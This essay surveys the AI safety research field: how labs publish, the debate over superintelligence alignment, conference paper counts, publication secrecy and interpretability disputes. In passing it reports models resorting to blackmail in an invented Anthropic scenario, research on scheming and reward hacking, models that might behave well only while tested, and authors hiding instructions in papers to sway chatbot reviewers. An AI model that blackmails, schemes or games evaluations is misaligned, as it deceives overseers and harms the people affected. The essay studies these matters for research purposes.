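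The gaps a researcher finds also depend on the harms they have in mind. *Brainrot* (2026) searched the technical reports that seven AI developers published with their models and argues that the industry overlooks addiction and the loss of human skills. A count that starts from large-scale accidents and misuse would miss that gap.

### Safety's share of what the labs publish

The 80 papers show how the labs divide their safety research, but not what share of their total research it makes up. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke (2026) tried to measure that share from the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in DeepMind's publication index. He used Google's Gemini model to estimate the probability that each work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a work as safety research if its safety probability rounded up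 to one, then fitted a trend for each company.

The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind from a low level, and fell at Anthropic. Finke had expected Anthropic to be well ahead. He concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone who looked only at recent output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally.

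This conclusion is too strong for the data. The companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or almost overlap, as Finke says. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so a few announcements could change its trend. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate site that the study had missed, and Finke agreed that he would have to add it. The fall at Anthropic may therefore be partly due to a change in where the company posts its work.

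DeepMind's safety share may also be low because the company does a lot of research in the natural sciences, which it can publish freely, and each of those papers lowers the share. Finke nonetheless thought that DeepMind's figure was closer than the others to how researchers actually divided their time, because a research index includes more than a company blog does.

A more basic difficulty is that the labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a lab publishes 10 safety papers and 40 others in one year, and 10 safety papers and 15 others in the next. Safety's share of its papers has doubled from 20% to 40%, but the lab has published no more safety research. It may just be keeping more of its other research secret. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* has the same problem. It classifies 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI, or 20%,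 as safety and reliability research, against 14% for universities. This doesn't mean companies devote a larger part of their effort to safety than universities do.

Counting papers also gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that took ten people a year. Finke proposed using preprints and weighting them by number of authors, which would help with this problem but not with secrecy.

### Who works on superintelligence?

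One reader told Finke that his question hardly mattered, because none of the companies was doing safety work that could prevent human extinction. Few people put it so harshly, but a common complaint is that the field has moved to problems it can solve on current models and set aside how to align systems far more capable than people.

Nguyen and Barnett (2026) made a similar complaint in *PSA*, a short LessWrong post from June. They had met someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Nguyen and Barnett could name only a few who were: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues an idea of Paul Christiano's, probably a new organisation called Sequent, and scattered academics and independent researchers. They described most other safety work, including evaluations, control and policy, as indirect.

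They later added parts of Google DeepMind to the list, for its agent foundations research and some of its work on debate. They called their first title, "almost nobody is working on alignment", unnecessarily provocative and narrowed it to people working *directly* on *superintelligent* alignment. They did not say the field was making a mistake, and both work on other parts of AI safety.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024), an independent alignment researcher, criticized researchers for flinching from the hard problem and working on easier ones. He illustrated this with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. In his view, when someone argues these researchers out of one excuse, they soon find another. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would settle on shared methods and then progress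 much faster, but he wrote that this hope was "basically dead".

A reader objected that, if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince other researchers that their projects were doomed, and doubted that he could. The reader conceded that flinching would explain such a failure. But this makes the diagnosis hard to test, because a researcher who disagrees for good reasons looks the same as one who is flinching. An organiser of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised as one of the few places where research was going well, also thought his blanket dismissal was silly.

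The commercial incentives that Delaney and colleagues describe are a simpler explanation for the labs' research choices, since labs pay for work that helps them soon. But Nguyen and Barnett were writing about the whole safety community, most of which doesn't sell AI products. Part of the explanation must therefore also apply outside companies. It could be flinching, funders' preferences or an honest belief that work on current models is more useful.

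The evidence that safety research neglects certain problems is mixed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) matched research agendas across the field to a list of problems that one school of thought considers central. It found 24 agendas that aim at the difficulty of specifying human values. Only six aim at corrigibility, which was on MIRI's list in 2014, so that problem gets some attention, but much less.

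Not all the critics want a return to theory. The earlier essay *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* argued that hardly anyone was tackling the core of the problem, but it also criticised theorists who had little contact with real models, because progress in deep learning had come from experiments.

### The case for incremental work

In the longest reply to *PSA*, Christiano estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work", in which he included research on supervising models, how their training carries over to new situations, interpretability, and provoking bad behaviour in tests. His estimate is compatible with the count of 604 technical safety researchers in 2025, so he mainly disagrees with Nguyen and Barnett about which work to call alignment.

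Christiano acknowledged that researchers had put far more effort into incremental improvements than into methods meant to work at any level of capability. Many of them hope to align systems slightly more capable than people and then use those systems to help align the next ones, which he called "building the plane as we fly it". He thought incremental methods had a real chance of failing if AI began to improve itself very quickly, and that machine learning researchers and effective altruists underrated more fundamental work. But he thought it was a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. His support for it carries some weight because ARC does the kind of research that the critics want, and he called ARC's work some of the most promising.

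He described a big increase in methods for detecting misalignment, and suggested that developing model organisms might be the best way to work on alignment. If this increase also happened at the labs, Delaney and colleagues were too pessimistic about model organisms, although they expected Anthropic to continue working on them.

Another reply suggested that the main dispute may be over what "superintelligence alignment" means. It can mean finding methods that work for an AI system of any capability, or only for the first superintelligent systems. The narrower goal could be much easier, and it might be enough if those first systems had time to work out how to align their successors. People who think the methods must work at any capability will see most work at the labs as irrelevant, while those who think the narrower goal is enough can reasonably expect lessons from today's models to carry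 over.

The critics reply that experiments on a superintelligent system could be fatal. One commenter accepted that theory without experiments has a poor record, but still preferred a method that would probably fail to one that required building the dangerous system first. Others compared the problem to building the first nuclear reactors. Physicists could not calculate from first principles exactly how a pile of uranium would behave, but they knew in advance that the reaction would grow exponentially past a certain threshold. They had measured their materials and had enough theory to know which measurements mattered. If the analogy holds, an incomplete theory may be enough to avoid disaster on the first attempt, though nobody has shown that alignment has an equivalent threshold.

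Many researchers no longer expect to have only one chance to get alignment right. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He argues that no new model will suddenly become powerful enough to take over, because models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be time for repeated attempts. If AI began to speed up its own development, Garriga-Alonso's points about slow improvement and smooth progress would become weaker.

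There is some evidence that incremental work has helped. Boaz Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, reports that as models have become more capable, they have also become more aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' rules. Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, adds that this improvement has not kept pace with the rising stakes. Dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to deliberate attacks remain unsolved, and he thinks researchers also need to align systems made up of vast numbers of agents, a subject on which Delaney and colleagues found no papers.

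### Evidence that would favour each side

Both sides are making predictions about systems that don't exist, but researchers can test some of these predictions on a smaller scale. They could ask people or weaker AI systems to oversee a stronger system on problems that the overseers can't solve but that can be checked independently, such as theorems with machine-checked proofs. They could then repeat the test with larger gaps in ability. The defenders' case would be much stronger if the overseers kept catching nearly all the mistakes and results from one generation of models predicted those for the next. The critics' case would be stronger if the overseers caught fewer mistakes as the gap grew, or if methods that had worked for years suddenly failed on a new model. It would also be stronger if theorists such as those at ARC developed a method that found serious failures in language models that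 ordinary tests had missed.

A failure in such a test would be more informative than a success, because a model that recognised the test and behaved well until it was over would get the same score as an aligned one. Delaney and colleagues mention the Volkswagen cars that produced fewer emissions during inspections than on the road. To tell the two kinds of model apart, researchers would need evidence besides behaviour, and interpretability is so far the main attempt to provide it.

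## Where do lab safety teams publish, and who checks the work?

In *Publish or perish* (2023), the AI professor David Krueger described several conversations in which he had urged safety researchers to publish at machine learning conferences. They objected that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger answered that strangers might have useful expertise, and that the researchers could learn to write such papers or hire someone to help. He concluded that funders might have to insist on work that outsiders can read.

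Krueger also offered a more cynical explanation, that researchers who don't publish have a "moat", because newcomers must come to them and nobody more skilled can expose the faults in their work. Commenters found this implausible, since anyone can read the Alignment Forum for free, and thought boredom with academic formalities explained the behaviour better. Krueger said he was only pointing out what not publishing protects people from, and wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

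He was talking about people outside the universities and the labs, such as regular users of LessWrong. Lab safety teams hire people for their research or engineering record, so few of them can claim they don't know how to write a paper. But researchers at a large company have many colleagues to talk to and plenty of other work to do.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, gave Transformer another reason. He said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center, said people who expect AGI within two years may not want to spend time writing.

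Speed is a good reason to announce a result before peer review, but a weaker reason not to submit the paper at all, because machine learning researchers usually put their papers online before they are reviewed. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins. The remaining reason not to submit is the work of writing the paper properly and answering the referees.

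### Five ways to publish

Safety researchers now use five main routes, and the lab teams use all of them.

| Route | Who reviews the work | How soon it appears | What a reader can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Other users, in public comments | At once | The argument, and any experiments for which the author shares code |
| Preprint | Moderators, who screen papers but don't referee them | Usually within days | Whatever the authors release |
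| Conference paper | Unpaid expert referees | Three months or more after submission | Often more, because conferences encourage authors to share code and data |
| Lab's own research site | The lab's staff | When the company approves it | Some open-source tools and methods, but rarely work on internal models |
| System card (a lab's safety report on a model) | The company, sometimes with outside testers it invites | With the model, in principle | Tests on the public model, if the company describes them fully |

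Some researchers strongly defend publishing in forum posts. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, a neuroscientist who had moved to LessWrong called waiting for peer review an "insane slowdown". Comments on a post are also public, unlike referees' discussions of a journal article. Another researcher guessed that, for some projects, getting results into a conference would at least halve the amount of research people did. A third, who writes for both forums and journals, replied that researchers can easily mistake their work for progress when a referee would quickly recognise it as a repeat of older work.

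How much scrutiny a post gets depends on how many people read it. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the organisers of a planned journal for alignment research, says that online publication is very fast and that a few papers get deep scrutiny, but that experts seldom examine any except the most popular. A popular forum post may therefore get a better review than a typical conference paper, while an obscure post may not be reviewed at all.

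Preprints are papers that authors put online before peer review. The main repository, arXiv, has rejected some forum posts, and commenters disagreed about why. Some thought its moderators didn't want such material, while others blamed authors who had done little more than convert a post into the right file format. One commenter had thoroughly rewritten and expanded two pieces of forum research as preprints and thought the effort was clearly worthwhile. Academics can find and cite a preprint more easily than a forum post, but the moderators' approval doesn't show that its results are right.

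Conference referees judge the results, but some are more careful than others. Reviewing is compulsory for many authors, difficult and unpaid, and the publication Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly leave it to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned this practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to make a chatbot write a favourable review. Even careful referees don't normally repeat a paper's experiments.

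Labs use their own sites to publish work that might otherwise never appear. OpenAI introduced its alignment blog in *Hello World* as a "lab notebook" for ideas too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper. In *Announcing*, a forum post on the day of the launch, an OpenAI alignment researcher explained that such research had no suitable outlet because it was often too short or informal for the company's main blog, and most OpenAI researchers weren't on LessWrong. Google DeepMind's alignment team also has a blog, which it uses mostly to announce papers. For one paper on reward hacking, the team wrote a LessWrong post for safety specialists and another post for machine learning researchers who knew less about the subject.

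Anthropic published Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models, on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Outsiders can run the tool and see whether they get the same results, which is a better check than reading a description, but they can't repeat an experiment on a model that Anthropic hasn't released.

### A safety paper and its critics

Outsiders can start criticising a lab's paper within days of its release. Nolan (2025) reported on one such paper on 4 April 2025, just after it came out, in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and warned of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". Some experts objected that the claims could not be evaluated properly because the concept of AGI was still too vague and the timeline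 too uncertain.

The objection came much sooner than a conference review would have, and it challenged the paper's premises, which specialists in the field may take for granted. But it appeared in a news article, and a journalist, unlike a referee, can't refuse to accept a paper until its authors answer an objection. Other researchers also can't reproduce a forecast the way they can rerun an experiment. They can only ask for clearer definitions and wait to see whether it comes true.

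A different problem arises if researchers choose experiments partly for their effect on the public. In one widely reported Anthropic study, AI models in an invented scenario resorted to blackmail. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment science team, who told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" and that the results had to be "visceral enough to land with people". That is one employee's account of the purpose, and a vivid result can still be correct. But a scenario designed to be memorable may be weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use, and policymakers are less likely than referees to ask about that.

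Transformer describes a more systematic critique of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The critics compared this research to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when researchers who hoped to find language were too ready to see it. They pointed out that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that people who worry about dangerous AI may over-interpret signs of it. The critics wanted stronger evidence because they took the risk seriously. Their argument gives outsiders a reason to repeat the experiments, but it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

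### Safety papers at the big conferences

Safety research has become a substantial part of the big machine learning conferences. In 2026 researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML had accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Based on titles and abstracts, the model sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

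| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold in seven years, and their share rose about 25-fold. The share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had made language models the field's main focus.

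The classes overlap, so a paper on why models state falsehoods could belong to safety or to truthfulness. The model that sorted the papers read only their abstracts, and the wording may have misled it. But it labelled only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so it wrongly included at most about 0.3% of that year's papers. It may have made more such mistakes in later years, as more ordinary papers dealt with language models and used safety vocabulary. Even so, its error rate would have had to rise enormously to account for most of the growth.

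The language model also sorted the safety papers into 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). The other eleven topics had at most 55 papers each, including agent foundations with 27. The smallest were control (9), strategy and forecasting (8), model organisms (5), biological risks (3) and the welfare of AI systems (2).

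Researchers do more work on some of these topics than the conference figures show. They may publish work on control or model organisms as preprints, forum posts or reports on a lab's site, none of which are counted. Each paper is also counted under only one topic, so an experiment with a deliberately deceptive model may be listed under "scheming and deception", which has 34 papers. Still, a researcher who reads only conference papers will see very little of some subjects that the safety community considers important.

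### Who writes the conference papers?

In a second pass, using the full texts of about 2,300 of the papers, a program searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for safety organisations and funders from a prepared list. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, a thank-you or just a mention. Each paper with a known organisation behind it also got a "primary" one, presumed to have led the work.

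By that measure, the MATS fellowship comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The order is uncertain because the method credits MATS even if it appears only in the acknowledgements, and it favoured Mila over the companies. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

Google DeepMind led about two in five of the papers it appears on, and someone else led the other 65. Many of those probably come from lab researchers mentoring fellows or working with university groups. This brings more people into the work, but a co-author from the lab can't check it independently.

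The three labs' figures add up to 232, about a tenth of the safety papers, so most safety research at these conferences comes from elsewhere. The total counts any papers the labs wrote together more than once, but the search may also have missed some affiliations. Open Philanthropy appears as a funder in 120 papers, while the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

The share of papers with a link to any known safety organisation or funder fell from 56% in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 papers with available texts). The 2019 figure is based on so few papers that one more or less would move it by 11 percentage points. But the number of papers clearly grew, from 5 to 150 for those with a known link and from 4 to 804 for the rest.

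These 804 papers are the best evidence so far that people outside the safety community now work on its subjects. Some of their authors may have ties to that community that the search missed, because it used a fixed list of organisations and could overlook a mentor thanked in an appendix. Others may study jailbreaks or interpretability without thinking of themselves as safety researchers. The data don't show whether these authors test the labs' claims or only work on similar problems. A study of who cites whom could help answer that, and the researchers who counted the papers suggest one as a next step.

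A reader of Transformer's article objected that most MATS fellows do publish at a main conference. MATS's first place in the ranking fits the general point, but we can't tell whether "most" is right from 48 papers and more than 600 participants, because a paper may have several fellows as authors and the count omits other conferences, such as ACL.

### What companies hold back

Conference reviewers and forum readers can check only the work that a company allows its staff to share. Transformer reported that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their publication rules around 2022, when both began to turn their research into products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, rather than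 whether it was right.

According to this former employee, the reviews also affected which projects people started, because few wanted to spend months on something they might not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher, perhaps the same person, said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. One or two anonymous sources can't establish how often OpenAI stopped a paper. But Miles Brundage also wanted more freedom to publish when he left the company in 2024.

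In the blog post *Hello World*, OpenAI said it wanted to share more of its alignment work, and share it earlier, because open discussion helps test and improve research. It promised that the blog's posts would be rigorous but did not say who has to approve them. The blog could therefore make publication easier without changing what communications and legal staff may remove.

Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect the company's lead in AI (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new policies included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals (Investing.com, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications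 to maintain AI edge*, 2025).

A safety researcher could welcome some of this, because delaying a paper that explains how to make models more capable may slow the race between the companies. However, Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Delaying publication can be justified when attackers could use a weakness, but not when the aim is to avoid embarrassment. Both The Next Web and Sherwood News retell the Financial Times's findings, and neither includes a response from Google.

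Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is sound. Suppose a lab runs 20 studies of its own models, and half of them find a serious weakness. If the lab publishes nine of the ten reassuring studies and three of the ten worrying ones, readers will see a weakness in 25% of the published studies, when the true figure is 50%. Peer review can't correct this, because referees don't see the eight studies the lab withheld.

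The companies also decide whether and when to publish a system card. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro as brief and short of detail, much like the one Meta published for Llama 4. That year, OpenAI also said it would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

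The lawmakers asked Google to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable and to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Without that definition, a company that promises a report "at deployment" could release a model to everyone, call it an experiment and postpone the report. A timetable would address late reports, but it wouldn't give readers a way to check them.

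### A code for safety research

Navaie proposed a more demanding remedy in July 2026, a code of eight principles for safety and alignment research. To support it, he examined ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met his standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

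Ten papers is a small sample, and Navaie gives the range of figures that would be compatible with finding no independent checks. When a sample of n papers contains no examples, the upper end of the 95% range he uses is

upper limit = z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

If the ten papers are a fair sample, independent checking could still be present in up to about 28% of alignment papers (3.84/13.84), but probably not in most of them. Navaie judged all ten himself and plans a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second judge.

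His test also misses replications done after a paper is published, and a larger sample won't fix that. A paper can cite only checks done before it came out, and outsiders usually repeat an experiment afterwards. The test therefore measures only how often researchers get an independent check before publication.

The eight principles ask researchers to:

- register their hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models before publication, unless the information would be dangerous;
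- report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest;
- make no claim stronger than the evidence;
- commission at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim;
- maintain datasets, benchmarks and models so that others can use them;
- publish critics' reports alongside the paper, and reward people who find flaws;
- keep an up-to-date list of what remains uncertain, with numbers where possible;
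- label speculation clearly and appoint people to argue the other side.

A reviewer gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 for each principle, depending on whether the practice is absent, partial or complete. Navaie tried the scoring on eight alignment papers and reports an agreement between reviewers of κ = 0.79. The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for agreement by luck. In its simplest form it is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

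If two reviewers would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.79 means they agreed about 90% of the time. So people can apply the code consistently, at least to a few papers. Their agreement doesn't show that papers with high scores are more often right, and Navaie says the code doesn't certify any AI system as safe.

The rule about secrecy may be the most useful part for the labs. A lab that can't release something could still earn full marks for transparency if it listed what it was withholding, gave its reasons, offered some route to access and stated when it would reconsider. Readers could then tell more easily whether a detail was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing, though they still wouldn't learn about studies the lab never mentions.

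The fourth principle would be the hardest to satisfy because a hostile replication takes time and money, and if the result concerns an unreleased model, the company would have to give its critics access to it. Navaie recognises that a lab which adopted the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided. He therefore wants conferences, funders and laboratories to use the scores, so that following the code wouldn't depend on one company's goodwill.

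### Paid referees and outside funding

The planned alignment journal would address the shortage of good reviewing more directly. Its managing editors, Riedel and MacKinlay, argue in *An Alignment Journal* that referees' attention is scarce because nobody pays for it. They intend to pay referees and credit them by name. Each accepted paper would carry a "reviewer abstract", in which the referees describe the paper's intended readers, contribution and weaknesses. AI tools would compare the referees' comments with the paper's text and look for errors that a program can detect. The editors also plan to publish the journal's turnaround times.

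At first the journal will favour conceptual and theoretical work, such as the theory of agents, safety proofs and scalable oversight, and related experiments. Such papers may deserve a stricter review than a blog post gets, but they rarely improve a benchmark score, so they have little chance of acceptance at a machine learning conference. The journal could help theorists sidelined by the labs' experimental style, but it will do less to check the labs' ordinary experiments on language models.

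All four of the journal's first advisers have worked at OpenAI or DeepMind: Geoffrey Irving, Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind safety researcher. They know the subject well, and Aaronson and Hutter have long academic records outside AI safety. Philanthropists will fund the journal, and the editors expect them to influence how it develops. Under the structure described in a later post, *The Alignment Journal*, a board of senior editors makes the scholarly decisions, so the journal's independence will depend largely on whom the board appoints as referees.

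Researchers can also check the labs' work without a journal if they have enough money and access. OpenAI contributes to The Alignment Project, which funds independent alignment research. But OpenAI also says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that work requiring frontier models and a lot of computing power is often difficult for independent researchers. A grant can pay for salaries and computers, but only the companies can provide access to their unreleased models.

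Rival labs have the staff and computing power to check each other's work, which most outsiders lack. In August 2025, Anthropic published findings from a pilot exercise in which it and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. A competitor has a motive to find faults that the developer would prefer to overlook, but it may go easy on a company that is testing its models in return.

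## What happened to the standing of researchers trained in the safety community?

Lab researchers can study models that hardly anyone outside the companies can examine, and this has changed who counts as an authority on AI safety. Many people who learned the subject through LessWrong, MIRI or a fellowship gained standing because the labs hired them, while theorists and people working alone mostly lost it. But authority at a lab doesn't guarantee respect at universities, and neither guarantees influence over what the safety community works on.

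### Who leads the labs' safety research?

Some of the best-known people in safety research at AI labs came through the safety community, some through academia, and at least two through both.

| Researcher | Work at a lab | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Leads alignment research at Anthropic | Both: a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory and a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
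| Rohin Shah | Leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team | Both: a Berkeley doctorate and effective altruism groups |
| Neel Nanda | Runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team | Mainly the safety community |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment researcher at Anthropic | The safety community: a MIRI research fellow |
| Sam Bowman | Alignment researcher at Anthropic | Academia: a professor at New York University |
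| Boaz Barak | Alignment researcher at OpenAI | Academia: a computer science professor at Harvard |
| Anca Dragan | Directs safety and alignment at Google DeepMind | Academia: a robotics professor at Berkeley |

Leike did his doctorate at the Australian National University and then developed an early version of RLHF at DeepMind, according to the Foresight Institute's *Jan Leike*, a profile in his own words. Transformer described him in March 2026 as leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team, while his MATS mentor profile, *Jan Leike*, lists him as co-lead.

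When Jan Leike was at DeepMind, he advised people in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* to study computer science and mathematics, publish a paper before applying for a doctorate, and meet their future colleagues at the top conferences. He also said his team would love to hire more people with a machine learning doctorate or equivalent experience. Richard Ngo remembers the team in 2018 as mostly people without such backgrounds, so Leike was apparently trying to change that.

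Shah was already a doctoral student when he took up safety. He started at Berkeley in 2014 and joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research centre at the university, in his fourth year, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. In his forum profile, *Rohin Shah*, he says he ran effective altruism groups at two universities and wrote the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new work in the field. FAR.AI's *Rohin Shah* lists his current title as team lead.

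Nanda became known partly through a popular online guide for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability. Barak was still at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #162*.

Hubinger comes from the most theoretical part of the community. In an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, he defended MIRI's early research, arguing that nobody then had capable general-purpose models to experiment on. But he said times had changed and "the best work to do is all empirical." Someone trained at MIRI could therefore do well at a lab, at least if they were willing to change their methods.

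Amanda Askell didn't have to become an experimentalist to the same extent. She has a doctorate in philosophy and worked at OpenAI before joining the group that founded Anthropic in 2021. W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* reports that she leads the Anthropic team that shapes Claude's character and is the main author of its "constitution", which describes how Claude should act. A chatbot that talks to millions of people about grief and relationships raises questions that philosophers are trained to think about, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to answer them well.

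This list shows that the labs didn't reserve senior posts for people with mainstream credentials. It can't be used to estimate what share of team leaders came by each route, because it includes only prominent people and no lab publishes the backgrounds of its team leaders.

A senior position also brings less power than the title suggests. Leike led a team at OpenAI that couldn't get the computing power the company had promised. Mrinank Sharma headed the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic until he resigned. In his farewell post, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, including in himself, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

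### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Academic respect has been harder to win. The clearest dispute is over mechanistic interpretability, which the labs and their trainees made popular. Natural language processing researchers, who had been studying the inner workings of language models for years, complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace part of the trouble to the word "mechanistic," which people use in four ways. The table applies each meaning to two imaginary studies that use the same method, describing the values inside a model without testing what those values cause.

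| Meaning | What it covers | A 2017 study by NLP researchers | A forum post by a MATS fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the internal causes of a model's behaviour | No | No |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI, especially language models | Yes | Yes |

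Only the narrow cultural meaning distinguishes the two studies, because it depends on who wrote them. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network".

"Induction heads" are a good example of the narrow technical meaning. Suppose a language model is given the sequence ABABA and correctly predicts B. Some of its attention heads, the parts that draw on earlier text, locate a previous A, and others retrieve the letter that came after it. To show that these heads cause the prediction and aren't just active at the right moment, a researcher has to interfere with them, for instance by switching them off, and see whether the model stops predicting B.

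Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover every step from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads would fail that test, because it would also have to cover how the model detects a repeating pattern and how it turns the letter it has found into a prediction.

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI in 2020 while studying programs that recognise images. Most interpretability research on such programs highlighted the pixels that had influenced an answer, and he wanted a name for a different approach. In 2021 his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had held their first large workshop on interpreting these models in 2018, and their main conference had added a separate track on the subject in 2020. Olah's approach had been new in computer vision, but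 in language research it continued work that others were already doing.

### Did the newcomers rediscover old methods?

Until mid-2023, the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its work on blogs, LessWrong and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed publishing at all because they thought it would help companies build more dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed. Reading lists in popular guides for newcomers often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so a new MATS fellow could easily miss earlier research.

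At least one of the complaints, about activation patching, is easy to check. Activation patching is a way to find where a model keeps a piece of information. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and copies an internal value from the first run into the second. If the model now places the Colosseum in Paris, that value carried the information about the city. Nanda's 2022 guide credited the technique to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found two papers from 2020 that had already applied it to neural networks. The guide also classified the technique as mechanistic but the paper it credited as non-mechanistic.

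The newcomers could also have avoided some known mistakes. In the late 2010s, NLP researchers often used probes, small programs trained to recover something from a model's internal values, such as whether a word is a noun. They later found that badly designed probes could seem to recover more from random values than from those of a trained model. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information. Saphra and Wiegreffe say newer methods share this weakness and researchers are repeating the old arguments about it.

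Much of the evidence that academics felt ignored comes from social media posts. In one, the NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov praised a new paper but complained that it left out about five years of earlier research. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote the paper, and Transformer reports that he has called the pursuit of mechanistic interpretability "misguided". So academics were annoyed with people in AI safety who didn't read their papers, not only with mechanistic interpretability.

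*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on how language models handle grammar, provides some data on the overlap in methods. In the 140 mechanistic papers it covers, the two most common approaches were probing and tests of the model's outward behaviour, both of which NLP researchers had used for years. But NLP methods would be expected to be common in research on grammar, and a count of methods can't show whether the researchers using them knew their origins.

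*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the newcomers defended their detailed explanations as giving deeper insight into how models behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the NLP side, partly agree. Earlier researchers had described single attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads act together and excited NLP researchers too. Saphra and Wiegreffe also found that the newcomers more often backed their claims about attention with causal tests.

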